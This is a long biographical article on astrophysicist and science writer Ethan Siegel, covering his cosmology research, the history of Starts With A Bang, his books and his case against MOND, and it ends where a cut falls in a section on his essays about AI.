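# Ethan Siegel: astrophysicist, teacher and author of Starts With A Bang

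## How did Ethan Siegel train as a cosmologist, and why did he leave research?

Ethan Siegel is an American theoretical astrophysicist and science writer, best known for Starts With A Bang, the physics and astronomy blog he began in 2008. His field is cosmology, the study of how the universe began, how it came to look as it does and how it may end. People who follow artificial intelligence come across him because he has also written about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about laypeople who try to do physics with them.

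Siegel grew up in New York and graduated from the Bronx High School of Science in 1996. He earned a degree from Northwestern University in 2000 that combined physics, classics and the university's Integrated Science Program. In 1997 he worked at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory outside Chicago. The biographical sketch at the end of his doctoral thesis, Siegel (2006), *Cosmological Perturbations and Their Effects on the Universe*, also lists a research job for NASA and work as a busboy in a kitchen in Rome.

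Siegel was unsure about further study, but took the physics examination for graduate school just in case. He first taught high school in Houston and Los Angeles, where he spent a year at King/Drew Medical Magnet High School. He liked parts of the work but did not want to continue. "I had a crisis," he told the Chronicle of Centralia, Washington, years later, though he did not regard it as a bad experience, because it made him work out what he wanted (Osowski, 2016, *Astrophysicist publishes book exploring the universe*). Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* helped turn him towards the history of the universe, and he entered the University of Florida in 2001. In a 2024 interview, FirstPrinciples' *5 Questions with Ethan Siegel*, he said that questions about the universe's history attracted him because they had long belonged to philosophers, theologians and poets, and physics can now answer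 some of them by measurement.

### How small differences became galaxies

At Florida, Siegel worked under the cosmologist James Fry on cosmological perturbation theory, the mathematics of how small differences in density in the early universe grew into galaxies and clusters of galaxies. The basic quantity is the density contrast, which physicists write as δ:

δ = (local density − mean density) / mean density

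A region of average density has a contrast of 0, an empty region has a contrast of −1, and a region with twice the average density has a contrast of 1. Siegel notes that a planet's contrast can reach about 10³⁰, while over distances of 100 megaparsecs (about 330 million light-years) or more, the contrast is nearly always far below 1.

The early universe was much smoother. About 380,000 years after the big bang it had cooled enough for electrons and nuclei to form atoms, and the light that then escaped still reaches the Earth as the cosmic microwave background. Astronomers infer from that light that density varied from place to place by about three parts in 100,000. A slightly dense region becomes denser as it pulls in matter, but the expansion of the universe slows this process, so a small contrast grows only in proportion to the expansion. Distances have stretched by a factor of about 1,090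 since the atoms formed, which would raise a contrast of 0.00003 to only about 0.03, or 3 per cent. That is too small for galaxies to have formed.

Dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from its gravity, makes up the shortfall. *Dark Matter in the Solar System* (Xu and Siegel, 2008) put it at about 23 per cent of the energy in the universe, against 4.4 per cent for ordinary matter. The paper called the evidence overwhelming, citing the microwave background, the large-scale distribution of matter and collisions between clusters of galaxies. Until atoms formed, the pressure of light kept ordinary matter from settling into clumps, but light does not push on dark matter, which had already begun to gather. On the scale of a galaxy, standard calculations give dark matter a density contrast of a few parts in a thousand by the time the microwave background was released. Growth by a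 factor approaching a thousand takes that past 1. Around that point the simple rule fails, and the region stops expanding with everything else and collapses under its own weight, with ordinary matter falling in after the dark matter. Small regions collapse first, and galaxies then grow by drawing in more matter and by merging.

### Two results from the thesis

Siegel received his doctorate in 2006. Much of his thesis is about what else these density differences might have done, and one chapter is about magnetism. Galaxies have magnetic fields of around a millionth of a gauss (the Earth's is about half a gauss). Physicists can explain how rotation and turbulence can strengthen a weak field, but they don't agree on where the first weak field came from.

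Siegel proposed a source that needs no new physics. Before atoms formed, light kept striking free electrons and protons. A proton is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron and scatters light over three million times less readily, so the light dragged the electrons along and hardly disturbed the protons. Electrical attraction pulled the two back together almost completely, but a tiny separation of charge remained, along with tiny currents that produced a magnetic field. He calculated that this field was about 10⁻²³ gauss when the atoms formed. Later processes would still have to strengthen it by a factor of 10¹⁷. Siegel cited an estimate that even 10⁻³⁰ gauss might be enough to start from, but conceded that nobody understood the amplification well enough to be sure. By his figures, the field was also far too weak for the Planck satellite, then in preparation, to detect.

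The other result is negative, and firmer. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which matter alone should not allow. The usual explanation is an additional component called dark energy. Some physicists hoped to explain the observations without it, suggesting that the lumpiness of matter might change the average rate of expansion enough to look like acceleration. In *Effects of Inhomogeneities on Cosmic Expansion*, Siegel and Fry tested this idea for a model universe containing only matter. They added up the gravitational energy and the energy of motion in all the lumps and put the total into the equation for the expansion rate.

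Even when it was growing fastest, the total was only about one part in 100,000 of the energy in the universe, and it stayed small when Siegel and Fry ran the calculation forward through another thousandfold expansion. They found that the full answer levels off and only the approximation breaks down. An approximate calculation can seem to show the effect growing without limit because its successive terms grow faster and faster. Their conclusion covers lumps smaller than the observable universe; for larger ones, they cited other people's objections.

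The thesis also includes some observational work. Siegel used 15 distant star-forming galaxies to estimate how much of the energy in the universe is matter, and got 21 per cent, with an error range of 9 to 51 per cent.

### Arizona and the acoustic scale

In the spring of 2007, Siegel was a teaching assistant in general physics at the University of Wisconsin. He then took a postdoctoral position, a fixed-term research job after a doctorate, at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory. There he joined a project studying a length that cosmologists use to measure distances.

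Sound waves travelled through the early universe while light and ordinary matter were bound together, and stopped when atoms formed. Pairs of galaxies are slightly more common at the separation that matches the distance the waves had covered. This distance, called the acoustic scale, is about 150 megaparsecs, or 490 million light-years, in today's universe. The microwave background gives its true length, so astronomers can measure how large it appears at different distances and work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times, which constrains dark energy. The method fails if this length has changed, and gravity could have changed it by moving galaxies over billions of years. Surveys then being planned needed to know the length to about 0.1 per cent.

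Seo, Siegel and colleagues (2008), in *Non-linear Structure Formation and the Acoustic Scale*, measured the change by simulation. They ran 40 model universes, each a cube roughly nine billion light-years across containing about a billion particles, each with the mass of a large galaxy. They started from small density differences, let gravity act, and compared the acoustic scale in the clumped matter with the original at four dates. The scale had shrunk by 0.20 per cent at the earliest date, a little over nine billion years ago, and by 0.45 per cent at the latest, about three and a half billion years ago. The latter is about two million light-years, slightly less than the distance from the Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy.

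Astronomers judge a galaxy's distance partly from how fast it recedes, and the galaxy's own motion distorts that measurement. When the simulations included this distortion, the shifts rose to 0.25 and 0.54 per cent. These two figures come from 27 simulations because a hardware fault had destroyed some of the data. The shifts are about the size theory suggested. Eisenstein, Seo and White had argued in *On the Robustness of the Acoustic Scale in the Low-Redshift Clustering* that any shift would come from matter falling together over that distance, an effect of around half a per cent.

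An error of half a per cent would spoil a measurement meant to be accurate to 0.1 per cent. But the shift is predictable, and Seo and colleagues could undo most of it. They estimated from the clumped matter how it had flowed, moved it back along those paths and measured again. The shift fell below 0.1 per cent at every date. Galaxies do not trace the underlying matter evenly, and they left that complication to a further paper, with Siegel listed as first author.

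The study with Xu, also from Arizona, estimated how much dark matter the Solar System has captured in 4.5 billion years. The Solar System has passed through some 200 solar masses of dark matter in that time, but nearly all of it went straight out again. A particle stays only if an encounter with a planet slows it below the speed it needs to escape the Sun. Xu and Siegel simulated at least 100 billion particles for each planet and estimated the total captured mass at about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass, roughly a tenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Even so, they put the density of dark matter in the Solar System at a thousand to a hundred thousand times that of its surroundings, which would matter greatly to laboratories trying to detect it. They acknowledge that their calculation never lets a captured particle leave, although later encounters with planets could throw much of the dark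 matter out again, so their density estimate may be far too high.

### Portland, teaching and the move to writing

That paper lists the address of Starts With A Bang, then a few months old, next to Siegel's university e-mail address. Later in 2008 he moved to Portland, Oregon, and gave up his research career. There is no sign that the work was going badly; the *Astrophysical Journal* had just accepted the paper on the acoustic scale.

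His stated reasons come from two newspaper interviews, both given some years after he left research. The Portland Tribune reported in January 2012 that he had decided against an ambitious research career, with its long hours, and wanted science outreach and a "fuller, richer life". In 2016 he told Osowski that when he had finished his studies he realised that the history of the universe was an amazing story, and that to get all of it one had to take a doctorate in theoretical astrophysics; "there's no reason for it to be that way," he said. He had a first book to promote by then, and the remark fits the book. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since the first is about the life he wanted and the second is about the work.

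Between research and writing, Siegel taught at the University of Portland and then at Lewis & Clark College, also in Portland. The Astronomical Society of the Pacific (ASP) describes both posts as professorships, but his title at Lewis & Clark, according to the college's *Whiz Bang Blog*, was visiting assistant professor, normally a temporary appointment. By early 2012 he was also science and health editor at Trapit, a company that selected web articles to suit its users' interests.

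Sources disagree about when writing became his full-time occupation. According to ASP's biography for a 2025 symposium, he left his position in 2015 to pursue science communication full-time, "founding Starts With A Bang". The founding date is wrong by seven years, so the date he left may also be unreliable. In May 2016 Osowski described him as writing about science professionally while still teaching occasionally at Lewis & Clark. The other date given, May 2018, comes from a post on his page at Patreon, a site where readers pay writers directly, in which he marked the start of full-time self-employment as a science writer. Big Think's *Ethan Siegel*, an author page that mentions a book from October 2017, still describes him as teaching at various colleges, though such pages often go years without revision.

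Both dates could be right if he gave up a regular post in 2015 and the last of his other paid work in 2018. Of the two, 2018 is better supported because it comes from Siegel's own account at the time.

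## How did Starts With A Bang begin, and where has it been published?

Siegel was still a researcher in Arizona when he began the blog. He published his first post, "Setting up for the blogosphere", on his own site on 17 January 2008. He has changed publishers several times since, and for long stretches had more than one at once.

| Home | Dates | What Siegel published there |
|---|---|---|
| His own site | From January 2008 | The original blog |
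| ScienceBlogs | March 2009 to October 2017 | Full posts at first; by November 2014, short versions and replies to readers |
| Medium | By November 2014 | Full essays, free and without advertising |
| Forbes | From 2016, probably until at least December 2020 | A regular column |
| Big Think | Probably from 2021 or later; still running in May 2026 | A regular column, plus an archive of older essays |
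| Substack | By August 2025; still running in June 2026 | A free newsletter, issued with Big Think |

### ScienceBlogs

Siegel introduced himself to readers at ScienceBlogs on 31 March 2009. Seed Media Group, publisher of the science magazine *Seed*, had launched this network of blogs in 2006. Writers joined by invitation, and the company did not edit their work. It wanted people who wrote about science as a hobby, and offered them a little money for posting regularly, according to Freethought Blogs' *The end of Scienceblogs. Long live Scienceblogs!* (2017). Jason Goldman, another of the bloggers, described his pay as "a tiny amount" in *Still here, for now*.

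What the network did offer was readers. By November 2010 Siegel's blog had drawn more than two million page views and 10,000 comments, as Lewis & Clark's *Physics professor wins international prize for his blog* (2010) reported. That is roughly 60,000 views a month since the start, and one comment for every 200 views. (Later accounts usually give the two million as a figure for January 2011, but he had passed it at least two months earlier.)

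The college's report was prompted by a prize Siegel won in 2010, the award for best blog from physics.org, a website of the Institute of Physics. He also won the public vote, ahead of *Wired* and *Discover*. The six judges liked his plain explanations of bewildering subjects. Some descriptions slightly overstate the prize. The college announced that he had the best physics blog in the world, and his biography at Big Think calls the prize the award for best science blog.

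In June 2011, Siegel's post "Where Is Everybody?" took third place in the science writing prize of 3 Quarks Daily, a website that collects essays on science and the arts. The judge, physicist Lisa Randall, praised him for simplifying estimates of probability without hiding how uncertain they were. In April 2013, RealClearScience put him first in its list of top science bloggers.

ScienceBlogs itself did less well. After *Seed* folded, the network carried on alone, then in partnership with National Geographic, then alone again until it closed on 31 October 2017. Chad Orzel, a physicist who blogged there from its first month to its last day, gives this history in *Go On Till You Come to the End; Then Stop* (2017). He doubted the business could ever have made much money, and thought mistakes had made things worse. But he was grateful, because the blog had led to his career writing popular physics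 books.

### Medium and Patreon

By 1 November 2014, well before the closure, Siegel was publishing his full essays on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, and leaving short versions at ScienceBlogs. He marked these "(Synopsis)" and ended them with a link to the full text. In *The Big Bang for Children (Synopsis)*, for example, Siegel (2014) complained that he had yet to see a good explanation of the big bang for children and sent readers to Medium for his own. The move may have been recent, since one reader commented that he hoped Medium was working out and that he missed the ScienceBlogs commenters.

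Many of those commenters stayed at ScienceBlogs, where Siegel went on answering them in a weekly post. Starts With A Bang (2015) is an example from the end of November 2015, after a week in which he had published six pieces. One was about a supposed UFO in a photograph from the International Space Station. Siegel remarked that nobody had caught his real mistake. He had written that the light bounced off a camera unit, but it had bounced off a window shutter on the Destiny laboratory. He then joked about Europeans playing a trick on Americans, which was another mistake because Destiny is an American laboratory.

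A reader asked a harder question that week about dark matter, which Siegel had written forms dense "hairs" around planets. The reader objected that if the particles have no preferred direction, a planet should gather only a slightly thicker haze. Siegel agreed that their motions are random overall, but pointed out that the Earth moves through them at 190 to 250 kilometres a second. The planet's gravity bends the paths of particles arriving from the same direction so that they meet behind it, as a magnifying glass focuses sunlight. Pierre Sikivie, who had sat on Siegel's thesis committee, had worked out this focusing in the 1990s.

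Siegel asked his readers on Medium for money through Patreon. In an appeal from about 2015, now in Big Think's archive as *The Universe needs you!*, he promised that everything would stay free to read in full. Supporters got a monthly newsletter of astronomical events, and those who gave at least $3 a month also got an early chapter of his first book. He was then $125 short of his next target, at which he would start a monthly podcast.

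He evidently reached it, because the second episode was due in the first days of December 2015. The podcast was free, and supporters got early access. It had been running for three years by episode 42, according to Due to Symmetry's *On the Starts with a Bang Podcast!*. That note was written by the episode's guest, who had talked with Siegel about what a person falling into a black hole would see.

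Guests also wrote for the blog, including the physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and Paul Halpern. An essay by Hossenfelder on quantum entanglement across the edge of a black hole is still in Big Think's archive.

### An "Ask Ethan" column

The best-known series is "Ask Ethan", in which Siegel answers a reader's question. ScienceBlogs' *Ask Ethan #60* (2014) is the short version of a column on whether the universe is losing energy. Counting back from #60, the series began around September 2013 if it was weekly from the start.

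The column opens, like most of his posts from those years, with a quotation, here from the rock musician Josh Homme on the advantages of disappearing for a while. Siegel then sets up the puzzle in steps, with a captioned picture after each. The universe was denser in the past, so it was also hotter. As space expands it stretches the light travelling through it, and stretched light carries less energy. For a single photon, a particle of light, the rule is

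E = hc / λ

where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and λ is the wavelength. By this rule, a photon released when the first atoms formed has only about 1/1,090 of its original energy left. Has the rest been destroyed? "Not so!" Siegel writes, and sends the reader to Medium for the reason.

One commenter took his answer to be that the contents of the universe lose energy by doing work as it expands, just as a hot gas cools when it pushes out a piston and transfers energy to it. Another reader pointed out the difficulty that a piston is outside the gas, but there is nothing outside the universe for it to push. Physicists disagree about this too. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has no agreed way to add up the energy of an expanding universe, and many physicists would say that the total isn't conserved. Siegel's "Not so!" is therefore too definite, at least in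 the short version.

He likes to give a firm verdict. In 2015 he considered whether aliens had built something around the star KIC 8462852, whose light dims oddly, and answered "Probably not." The summary at Big Think ended with "No, it's not aliens" when 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the Solar System, prompted similar speculation in 2025.

### Forbes, Big Think and the newsletter

By most accounts, Siegel began writing for Forbes in 2016. His terms are not public, but Orzel, who had joined as a contributor the year before, described his own in *Big Blog News*. Forbes paid Orzel and gave him a new audience, but it wanted only certain subjects, so he kept his more mathematical posts and those about academic life for ScienceBlogs.

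Some of Orzel's readers disliked the change, complaining that Forbes split long posts over several pages, tracked visitors and shut out people who blocked advertisements. One noticed less conversation under the posts. The software also added share prices wherever a writer named a company, even in an article about the physicist Enrico Fermi that mentioned Google. Siegel's readers at Forbes would have seen the same pages, which may be one reason a free version without advertising had appealed to them on Medium.

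The University of North Texas saved a copy of Siegel's Forbes profile in December 2020, so he probably moved to Big Think, an online magazine of ideas, in 2021 or later. Big Think was still publishing him in May 2026, when the top column on his author page was about how Joseph Weber looked for gravitational waves in the 1960s.

The magazine also took over much of his earlier work, which can mislead anyone trying to date it. Its archive has dozens of essays from 2015, and in some of them Siegel welcomes readers "here on Medium". ScienceBlogs, which survives as an archive under new owners, can mislead in the same way because it includes his first post, written in January 2008, more than a year before he joined the site.

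Siegel and Big Think also publish a free newsletter, *Starts With A Bang*, through Substack, an e-mail publishing service. It had over 61,000 subscribers in May 2026 and over 63,000 in June. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, ranked it 15th among Substack's free science titles. ASP also lists *Scientific American* and the *Wall Street Journal* among the places that have published Siegel, and he wrote a column for Space Place, NASA's website for children.

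### What he wants readers to learn

In a description of the blog quoted by Scout Archives' *Astrophysics -- Blogs*, Siegel promises to cover both what scientists have learned about the universe and "how we know it". In October 2016, *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, included him in an article on physicists who blog and printed his motto: "The Universe is out there, waiting for you to discover it." He told FirstPrinciples in 2024 that the universe is the one thing all people have in common, and that everyone should be able to know its story.

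In an April 2025 essay for FirstPrinciples' *Explorations in Science and AI*, *Why science literacy could be the most important skill you never learned*, Siegel argued that people surrounded by misinformation need to understand science to make good decisions. He wrote that reading widely or searching the web is not enough, because readers also have to weigh evidence and tell credible claims from misleading ones. He had made part of this argument more bluntly in an older essay, still available on Big Think, where he wrote that high intelligence is "no excuse" for rejecting good scientific information.

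Because of that concern, he also writes about subjects outside astrophysics. In 2025 he wrote about laser eye surgery and about peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal accepts it. He argued that peer review is worth having even though passing it does not make a paper true. He also attacked NASA's plans to cut back on science, arguing that the agency's 1958 founding law made expanding human knowledge its top priority. His view of NASA's purpose is reasonable, but the law supports it less strongly than he suggests. It lists knowledge first among eight objectives but does not rank them, and it requires only that NASA's work serve "one or more".

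His most contested piece of this kind is about Covid-19. In 2021 a group of researchers, most of them in the United States and Britain, called in the journal *Science* for a proper investigation into where the virus came from, including the possibility of an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan. Siegel later argued that it had not come from a Chinese laboratory. The researchers had not claimed to know what an inquiry would find, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Many virologists share Siegel's view that the virus most likely passed to people from animals. But China has not released all the early records, and without them nobody has been able to rule out an accident. The researchers could therefore be right to ask for an inquiry even if an animal origin is more likely.

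## What are his books about, and how were they received?

In 2009, Siegel was preparing an introductory astronomy course and could not find a textbook that told the subject as a story, covering what people first wanted to know, how they found out and what new questions the answers raised. He wrote his first full-length book to fill that gap, as Allbery (2020) recounts in *Beyond the Galaxy, by Ethan Siegel*. World Scientific published the book in December 2015.

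### Beyond the Galaxy

The first chapter of *Beyond the Galaxy* covers everything up to about 1900, from the phases of the Moon to the discovery of radioactivity, in 47 pages, and the other chapters cover the century or so since. According to CERN Courier's article *Beyond the Galaxy* (2016), the first six chapters explain what cosmologists know, and the next five discuss open problems, such as why there is more matter than antimatter.

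Siegel writes at length about ideas that turned out to be wrong. One is "tired light", the proposal that light from distant galaxies looks redder because it loses energy on the way, not because space is expanding. The idea was reasonable when physicists first suggested it, but it cannot explain why distant exploding stars brighten and fade more slowly than near ones, as they should if space is expanding. The physicist Jonah Miller liked this side of the book best. He wrote in *Book Review* (2015) that many authors explain how scientists disproved an old idea, but Siegel also shows why sensible people believed it.

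The book has no equations, and CERN Courier recommended it to absolute beginners. Other reviewers thought it was more demanding. Sabine Hossenfelder, in *Book review* (2015), called it the "missing link between cosmology textbooks and popular science articles". She found the explanations "infallibly clear", but she did not think Siegel was the most lyrical writer, and she found that some diagrams contained more than the text explained.

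The most detailed criticism came from an astronomer who was looking for a textbook for a cosmology course and wrote a blog post also titled *Beyond the Galaxy* (2016). The astronomer thought Siegel explained some jargon poorly, including "baryon acoustic oscillations", the sound waves he had studied in Arizona, and included so much material that students might struggle to pick out what mattered. But after reading the book, the astronomer could explain some difficult particle physics for the first time, and would consider it "very seriously" for the course.

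Several of these reviewers had a connection with Siegel. Hossenfelder disclosed that she wrote for him once a month and had received a free copy, Miller had an advance copy and reposted his review with Siegel's permission, and the astronomer knew Siegel slightly. Allbery mentions no such tie. He gave the book eight out of ten, though he found Siegel a bit repetitive about how theories develop and complained about the book's textbook price. One of Hossenfelder's readers said the hardback cost $98 and that they would have bought it at once for $35.

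### The case against MOND

Hossenfelder noted that Siegel keeps to well-established physics except when he discusses what dark matter and dark energy might be. The main rival to dark matter is MOND, modified Newtonian dynamics, which changes the law of gravity or motion instead of adding unseen matter. Siegel set out his case against it in an "Ask Ethan" column, probably from 2015, now archived as Big Think's *Is it possible that our problems indicate a flaw in the theory of gravity?*

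Siegel begins with two planets whose orbits did not match Newton's law of gravity. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus moved first faster and later more slowly than the law predicted. An unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers calculated where that planet should be and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit turned by 43 arcseconds a century more than predicted, about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers looked for another hidden planet, but Newton's law was inaccurate, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915. So when galaxies do not move as expected, the cause could be either unseen matter or an inaccurate law of gravity.

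Stars at the edge of a galaxy should move slowly, like the outer planets of the Solar System. In the 1970s Vera Rubin found that they move about as fast as stars further in. The physicist Moti Milgrom suggested in the early 1980s that gravity follows a different rule where the acceleration it produces is extremely small, below a threshold a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Far from the centre of a galaxy, the speed v of the stars then settles at a constant value:

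v⁴ = G M a₀

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and M is the mass of the galaxy's ordinary matter. For a galaxy with ordinary matter equal to 60 billion Suns, this gives about 175 kilometres a second. A galaxy with 16 times as much would rotate twice as fast.

Siegel gives the same rule for speed in a later article for Big Think, but mistakenly writes that below the threshold the acceleration "reverts to that minimal value". If it did, stars farther out would move faster. For the speed to stay constant with distance, the acceleration has to keep falling, but less steeply than in Newton's law.

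In the column, Siegel sets three tests for any new theory. It must reproduce all the successes of the theory it would replace, explain the observations that prompted the new one, and make new predictions that observers can check. MOND passes the second test, and Siegel readily says that it fits the rotation of galaxies better than dark matter does. If rotation were the only evidence, he would call MOND the clear front-runner.

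He argues that MOND fails the first. General relativity correctly predicts how mass bends starlight and how gravity slows clocks, and it provides the framework for the big bang. MOND either doesn't explain these things or conflicts with the data. According to his later article, it predicts speeds in galaxy clusters that are 50 to 80 per cent too low. A supporter could change gravity a second time to fix this, but cosmologists have a saying that you may invoke the tooth fairy only once. Clusters might instead contain more ordinary matter than astronomers have found, but the nuclear reactions of the first few minutes after the big bang limit how much exists, and Siegel sees no room for more.

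Collisions between galaxy clusters are even harder for MOND to explain. Most of the ordinary matter in the two clusters is gas, which collides, heats up and gives off X-rays. Yet the bending of light shows that most of the gravity is elsewhere, as if something had passed straight through the collision. Clusters that have not yet collided don't show this separation. Siegel also points to the cosmic microwave background, where sound waves in the early universe left hot and cold patches that are strongest at certain sizes. These sizes appear as a series of peaks on a graph, and dark matter explains the heights of the peaks.

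He concluded that MOND was "not yet a viable alternative", though it deserved more work and might be a clue to a fuller theory. He said he would change his mind if someone produced a version that passed all three tests. He was less patient in the later article, writing that modified gravity needs "an unhealthy amount of self-delusion" on the largest scales.

Siegel says little about how MOND does on his third test, though it does rather well. In 1983 Milgrom predicted how stars should move in faint, spread-out galaxies, where gravity is weak throughout. Astronomers had not yet measured many of these galaxies, and when they did, his predictions were largely right. According to Discover's *Dark Matter Deniers*, these galaxies helped change the mind of Stacy McGaugh, an astronomer now at Case Western Reserve University who had been a dark matter enthusiast until the mid-1990s.

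McGaugh also has an answer on the microwave background. In 1999 he calculated what it should look like without dark matter, on the assumption that MOND made no difference so early in the universe. He correctly predicted a small second peak, but the third turned out higher than his calculation allowed. On his website, *The MOND pages*, he argues that this refutes his simple assumption and not MOND itself. He is entitled to say so, but it leaves MOND with no prediction for a peak that dark matter explains. (Siegel overstates the point in the other direction when he writes that the third peak would not exist without dark matter or something equivalent. McGaugh's calculation does produce one, but it is too low.)

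Siegel and McGaugh disagree less than their tone suggests. In a paper quoted in *MOND Theory Primer*, McGaugh calls MOND "an incomplete depiction of reality" that still lacks a satisfactory version compatible with relativity. He wants to know why such a simple rule works so well in galaxies if it is wrong. In 2021 the physicists Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a relativistic version that reproduces the peaks. But it needs an extra field that behaves like dark matter in the early universe, and Siegel objects that such additions make MOND less simple. Clusters are also still a problem, because MOND in its original form needs about a fifth of the usual dark matter there, as PBS's *What If Our Understanding of Gravity Is Wrong?* explains.

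Some of MOND's supporters have since conceded problems with it. The astrophysicist Indranil Banik wrote in 2022, in The Conversation's *Dark matter*, that MOND explained observations much better than dark matter over a vast range of scales. Two years later he and Harry Desmond concluded that MOND "as presently formulated" was no longer viable, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Dark Matter's Main Rival Theory Dead?* One reason was that, under MOND, the gravity of the rest of the galaxy should slightly alter Saturn's orbit, but radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft showed no sign of this.

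In 2025 astronomers were still arguing over another test, whether widely separated pairs of stars orbit each other faster than Newton's law allows. Most astronomers favour dark matter, as Cooper notes in *Cosmic combat*, and it is still the standard account in 2026. But by the end of 2025 no laboratory had confirmed detecting a dark matter particle. Siegel's verdict of "not yet" has therefore held up, and MOND's success in galaxies still needs an explanation.

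### Treknology

Siegel's next book, the lighter *Treknology* (Voyageur Press, October 2017), is about the technology of *Star Trek*. He said in *Treknology looks at Star Trek gizmos* (2017) that he had been a fan since he discovered *The Next Generation* as a child. The book covers 28 topics in 216 heavily illustrated pages. For most, Siegel traces a device through the fictional history of the series, explains the science it would require and considers how close engineers are to building it.

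Take the transporter, which beams people from a starship to a planet. The makers of the series invented it to save time in filming, as Siegel knows, but he treats it as a real machine and asks how it could work. It might send the body's atoms themselves, or only a description of them from which to build the body again. He finds the second more plausible, according to Washington Free Beacon's *The Science of Boldly Going Where We've Gone Before*. The trouble is that quantum physics limits how complete the description can be. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle states that

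Δx × Δp ≥ ħ / 2

where Δx is the uncertainty in a particle's position, Δp is the uncertainty in its momentum (mass times velocity) and ħ is a very small constant of nature. Suppose the machine locates every particle to within a tenth of the width of an atom. The speed of a carbon atom is then uncertain by at least 260 metres a second. For an electron, which is far lighter, the figure is about 5,800 kilometres a second, more than twice its typical speed in a hydrogen atom. A body rebuilt from such measurements would not have the same chemistry. Physicists can get round the limit for single particles by transferring a particle's state without measuring it, which destroys the original state, but a person has something like 10²⁸ atoms.

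Warp drive, for travelling faster than light, gets similar treatment. The physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a solution to Einstein's equations in which a bubble of distorted space carries a ship along, but it calls for negative mass, which nobody knows how to make. Siegel named warp drive among the three technologies furthest from reality when he spoke to McCann (2017) for *How Does Star Trek Tech Hold Up to Today's Devices?*

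The computing section covers androids and the holodeck, a room that simulates other places. Siegel considers how the body of Data, the android officer in *The Next Generation*, might work, and elsewhere in the book he asks how far off a universal translator is. The Free Beacon's reviewer enjoyed this but thought the subject "a dead end", because people in *Star Trek* stay the same however much their technology changes. The reviewer also complained that artificial intelligence in the series is a tame and useful tool, and that hardly anyone asks the machines whether they like serving humans. That criticism applies more to the series than to Siegel, and it isn't quite fair to the series, since a well-known episode from 1989 centers on a hearing to decide whether Data is a person or the property of Starfleet.

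Other reviewers were warmer. In *Star 'Treknology'*, a review for NPR, the astrophysicist Adam Frank thought Siegel's delight in the subject set the book apart from other "The Science of..." books, and praised its account of the transporter as concise and complete. Glester (2018), in *Boldly going to a galaxy far, far away*, pointed out that earlier books had covered warp drives and transporters, and preferred the less familiar topics, such as synthehol, a drink that intoxicates without a hangover. Siegel found that researchers have tested real substances with some of its properties.

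### The later books

Siegel wrote his first children's book, *The Littlest Girl Goes Inside an Atom*, with the particle physicist Laura Manenti. In it, a girl who wants to know what pizza is made of shrinks until she can see molecules, then atoms and the particles inside them. The Chronicle reported in 2023 that the book is for children of about seven to ten and has a section to help adults answer their questions.

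*Infinite Cosmos* followed in October 2024. It was National Geographic's first book on the James Webb Space Telescope, with an introduction by the physicist Brian Greene. About half the book covers building and launching the telescope, and half covers its observations. In an excerpt published by Big Think, Siegel explains why the colours in the telescope's pictures are not what an eye would see. The telescope detects infrared light, which is invisible, so astronomers usually show the shortest wavelengths as blue and the longest as red.

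The Space Review praised the half of *Infinite Cosmos* on science but found the story of the telescope's development "a little airbrushed". Siegel hardly mentions the delays, the overspending or the threats of cancellation, including one from a House of Representatives committee in 2011. The journalist Leonard David praises his account of the "nail-biting" engineering problems in an endorsement on the page for the book published by Penguin Random House. Such endorsements exist to sell books, so the independent review deserves more weight.

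*The Grand Cosmic Story*, which National Geographic published in October 2025, is a history of the universe in which every two-page spread covers 100 million years. The universe's 13.8 billion years take 138 spreads, and everything since the extinction of the dinosaurs fits on one of them. This scale conveys how long the universe has existed, but it is awkward for the beginning, because the 380,000 years before the first atoms, which Siegel studied for his doctorate, are less than half a per cent of the time the opening spread covers. Siegel made the book with the designer William Lidwell and the artists Mark Garlick and Jon Lomberg, who had worked with Carl Sagan on *Cosmos*.

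Sources disagree on how many books he has written. ASP credited him with five before *The Grand Cosmic Story*. Four of these must be the ones described above, and the fifth is probably *Starts With a Bang*, an earlier collection that Hossenfelder mentions. In 2023 The Chronicle also listed an *Encyclopedia Cosmologica*, but that was almost certainly the working title of *The Grand Cosmic Story*, since the crowdfunding page for *Encyclopaedia Cosmologica* names the same four creators and the same plan. Siegel's Big Think page puts the total at four, perhaps leaving out the early collection and the children's book.

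## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence, and what has he argued?

Siegel wrote about the fictional androids of *Star Trek* in 2017, but his known essays on real artificial intelligence begin in October 2024. By then astronomers had used machine learning for years, including to find planets around other stars that older methods had missed. In July 2024 Siegel had talked with Anil Ananthaswamy, author of *Why Machines Learn*, a book on the mathematics of AI. Siegel's first subject came from that October's Nobel Prize in Physics, his second from an invitation to write questions for a test of AI, and his third from e-mails sent by laypeople who had worked out theories of physics with chatbots.

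Machine-learning programs find patterns in examples, called training data. Developers first train a large language model (LLM) on a very large amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and after each prediction the training software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the right word more probable. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. They have also trained many recent models on problems with checkable solutions, which teaches the models to work in steps before answering.

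### A Nobel Prize for neural networks

The 2024 physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks, and some physicists complained that this was computer science. Siegel, in *How ideas from physics drive AI*, defended the choice. A neural network is a set of connected nodes, loosely modelled on brain cells. Hopfield, a physicist, borrowed the mathematics of magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. In his network each node has a value s of +1 or −1, and the whole network has an energy:

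E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

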